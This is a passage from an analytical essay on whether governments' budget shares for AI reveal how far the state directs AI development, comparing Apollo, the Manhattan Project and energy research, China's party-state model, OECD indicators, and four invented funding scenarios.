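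Definitions mattered then as well. Apollo received $3.0 billion of NASA's $4.5 billion in its peak year, so counting the whole agency would have raised the programme's budget share to 3.3%. Because NASA is a civilian agency, Apollo's share of the military budget was zero, although the programme was a response to Soviet successes in space. The Manhattan Project belonged to the Army, but congressional leaders gave it effectively unlimited funding without knowing what it was for. An outsider would have had little chance of finding atomic research in the published budget.

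The bigger difficulty with the comparison is that the government was the only customer for the bomb and the Moon rocket, whereas frontier AI has private customers and investors. Public spending on those earlier projects was therefore close to their total cost. Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta plan capital expenditure in 2026 equal to about 2.3% of American GDP, over five times Apollo's peak share, though some of it is abroad and not all of it is for AI. Most of the data centres they plan would still be built if the federal government stopped buying AI.

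Energy research is a closer match because its results had to succeed in the market. It cost more in total than Apollo, yet the Congressional Research Service notes that people have generally judged it less successful. Its goals sometimes conflicted, and changes in oil prices could undo its work. Congress set up the Synthetic Fuels Corporation to support large projects that industry considered too risky, but it ended in 1986, partly because energy had become cheaper. The match is imperfect because AI companies today are eager to build at their own expense. Still, energy research shows that a government can spend a great deal on a commercial technology without controlling what happens to it.

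### Two readings of a low share

AI's recorded share of public spending is low in most countries. This may mean that governments aren't leading its development. Ben Buchanan, who advised President Biden on AI, made a version of this argument in a March 2025 interview with Ezra Klein of the New York Times. He said that defence money had paid for earlier breakthroughs such as nuclear weapons and the early internet, and that this funding gave the government an understanding of each technology and some power to shape it. By default, he said, the government has neither with AI.

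Good evidence supports this view. The largest known public AI supercomputer has about 3% of the capacity of the largest company site. When the Pentagon wanted to use Claude for purposes that Anthropic had ruled out, the dispute ended up in court, which would have been very unlikely if the government had built the model itself. The Pentagon was also too small a customer to gain much leverage by threatening to cancel its agreement, so it used legal powers instead.

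The other interpretation begins at that last step and takes a low share to mean that the state gets companies to pay for what it wants. Margaret Pearson, Meg Rithmire and Kellee Tsai argue in *Party-State Capitalism in China* (2021) that the Communist Party's control reaches well beyond state-owned companies, through party organisations inside private firms and state investment in them. A government budget would show very little of this control.

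Beraja and colleagues found some evidence that Chinese public money attracts private money, since private venture funds tended to follow government funds into the same companies. The pattern was stronger when local government funds backed companies with a weak record, which is easier to explain if private investors treated the state's choice as a signal than if both kinds of investor liked the same firms.

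The IMF takes a similar view of China's economy as a whole. It wants the government to scale back industrial policy that the IMF considers unwarranted, arguing that it misdirects resources. This criticism makes sense only if state support changes where companies invest.

Outside China, the argument relies more on rules than on subsidies. In its comparison of the three American programmes, the Congressional Research Service mentions experts who think regulation and economic incentives do more than new research to get companies to adopt a technology. American export controls on AI chips also steer companies without a subsidy.

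Much of the disagreement is about what companies would have done without government support. American companies would probably have built much the same data centres. The federal write-off for new equipment, the broadest subsidy they get, has a lasting value of about 1% of what the four largest spenders plan to invest in 2026, which seems too little to explain the boom. The American government has more influence over who can buy the chips, and which suppliers the armed forces may use, than over how much companies invest. The case that the state directs investment is considerably stronger in China, where the same firms are subject to state funding, cheap credit and party pressure.

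A low budget share can't show whether a government has left AI to the market or is directing it with little spending, because both interpretations predict a low share. A high share is more informative because it rules out the first interpretation. Supporters of the second risk making it impossible to disprove if they count both heavy and light spending as evidence of state direction. They need cases where a company changed its plans because of what the government did.

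### Measuring state control directly

Some indicators try to measure state control without using budget data. The OECD's Product Market Regulation indicators score countries from 0 to 6, with higher scores for rules that are less friendly to competition. Part of the score covers the state's role in business, including how many industries have state-owned companies, whether the government has special voting rights in private firms, and how far it controls prices.

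These indicators would capture some things that a budget share misses. If a government sold its shares in a telecoms company but kept a veto over its decisions, for instance, the veto would still count. But the indicators cover whole economies rather than AI specifically, and the OECD updates them only about every five years. They also measure the rules as written, so the score wouldn't change if a defence secretary blacklisted one AI company or an official quietly reassured the board of another.

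The IMF researchers' estimate of Chinese industrial policy is another possible measure. It captures more of the state's influence over companies than a budget does, but it too covers the whole economy.

### Four cases

An invented country shows what the ratios can and can't distinguish. Its GDP is $1,000 billion, its government spends $400 billion a year, and someone spends $10 billion a year on frontier AI. There are four ways this could happen:

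- In a **state-run project**, the government buys the computers, hires the researchers and pays the full $10 billion.
- With **contracted laboratories**, the government pays private companies $10 billion to build models for it.
- With **subsidised companies**, firms spend the $10 billion, but they borrow half of it from the government. The budget records a 10% subsidy on the $5 billion of loans.
- With **little involvement**, companies spend $10 billion of their own, and the government gives universities $0.5 billion for unrelated AI research.

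| Case | Recorded AI spending | Share of budget | Share of GDP | Public share of all AI spending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State-run project | $10 billion | 2.5% | 1.0% | 100% |
| Contracted laboratories | $10 billion | 2.5% | 1.0% | 100% |
| Subsidised companies | $0.5 billion | 0.125% | 0.05% | 5% |
| Little involvement | $0.5 billion | 0.125% | 0.05% | About 5% |

The budget share and the GDP share both separate the two cases where the government pays from the two where companies do. Neither distinguishes a state-run project from contracted laboratories, or subsidised companies from little government involvement. The public share of all AI spending can't make those distinctions either, but unlike the other two ratios, it would show that 2.5% of the budget was paying for the whole national effort.

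Counting the loans at their full value would distinguish the subsidised companies from the case with little government involvement, because recorded support would rise to $5 billion, or 1.25% of the budget and half of all AI spending. Distinguishing a state-run project from contracted laboratories requires non-financial information, such as who owns the computers and who decides what to train on them.

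AI's share of the military budget depends mostly on which ministry pays. If this country's armed forces have a budget of $25 billion and run the state project themselves, AI accounts for 40% of military spending. That share falls to zero if the science ministry runs the same project, even if the army is the first to use the models.

Budget shares mislead most when state-owned companies do the spending. Suppose such a company pays the $10 billion out of its own profits. The budget may record nothing, which would make every budget ratio lower than in the case with little state involvement. Yet the state owns the computers and can replace the managers, so this is much more like a state-run project. An analyst who relied on budget shares would rate the state's involvement as low when it is high. Both China and the Gulf states have companies of this kind.

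The United States partly fits three of the four cases. It has small contracts with leading laboratories, tax relief for data centres, and large areas of AI development that the government has mostly left alone. The Pentagon's $46 billion request for AI infrastructure would have added spending worth about 0.14% of GDP if Congress had provided the money and the Pentagon had spent it in one year. That increase would have been a clear sign of greater government involvement, but it would not have shown which kind of involvement was growing.
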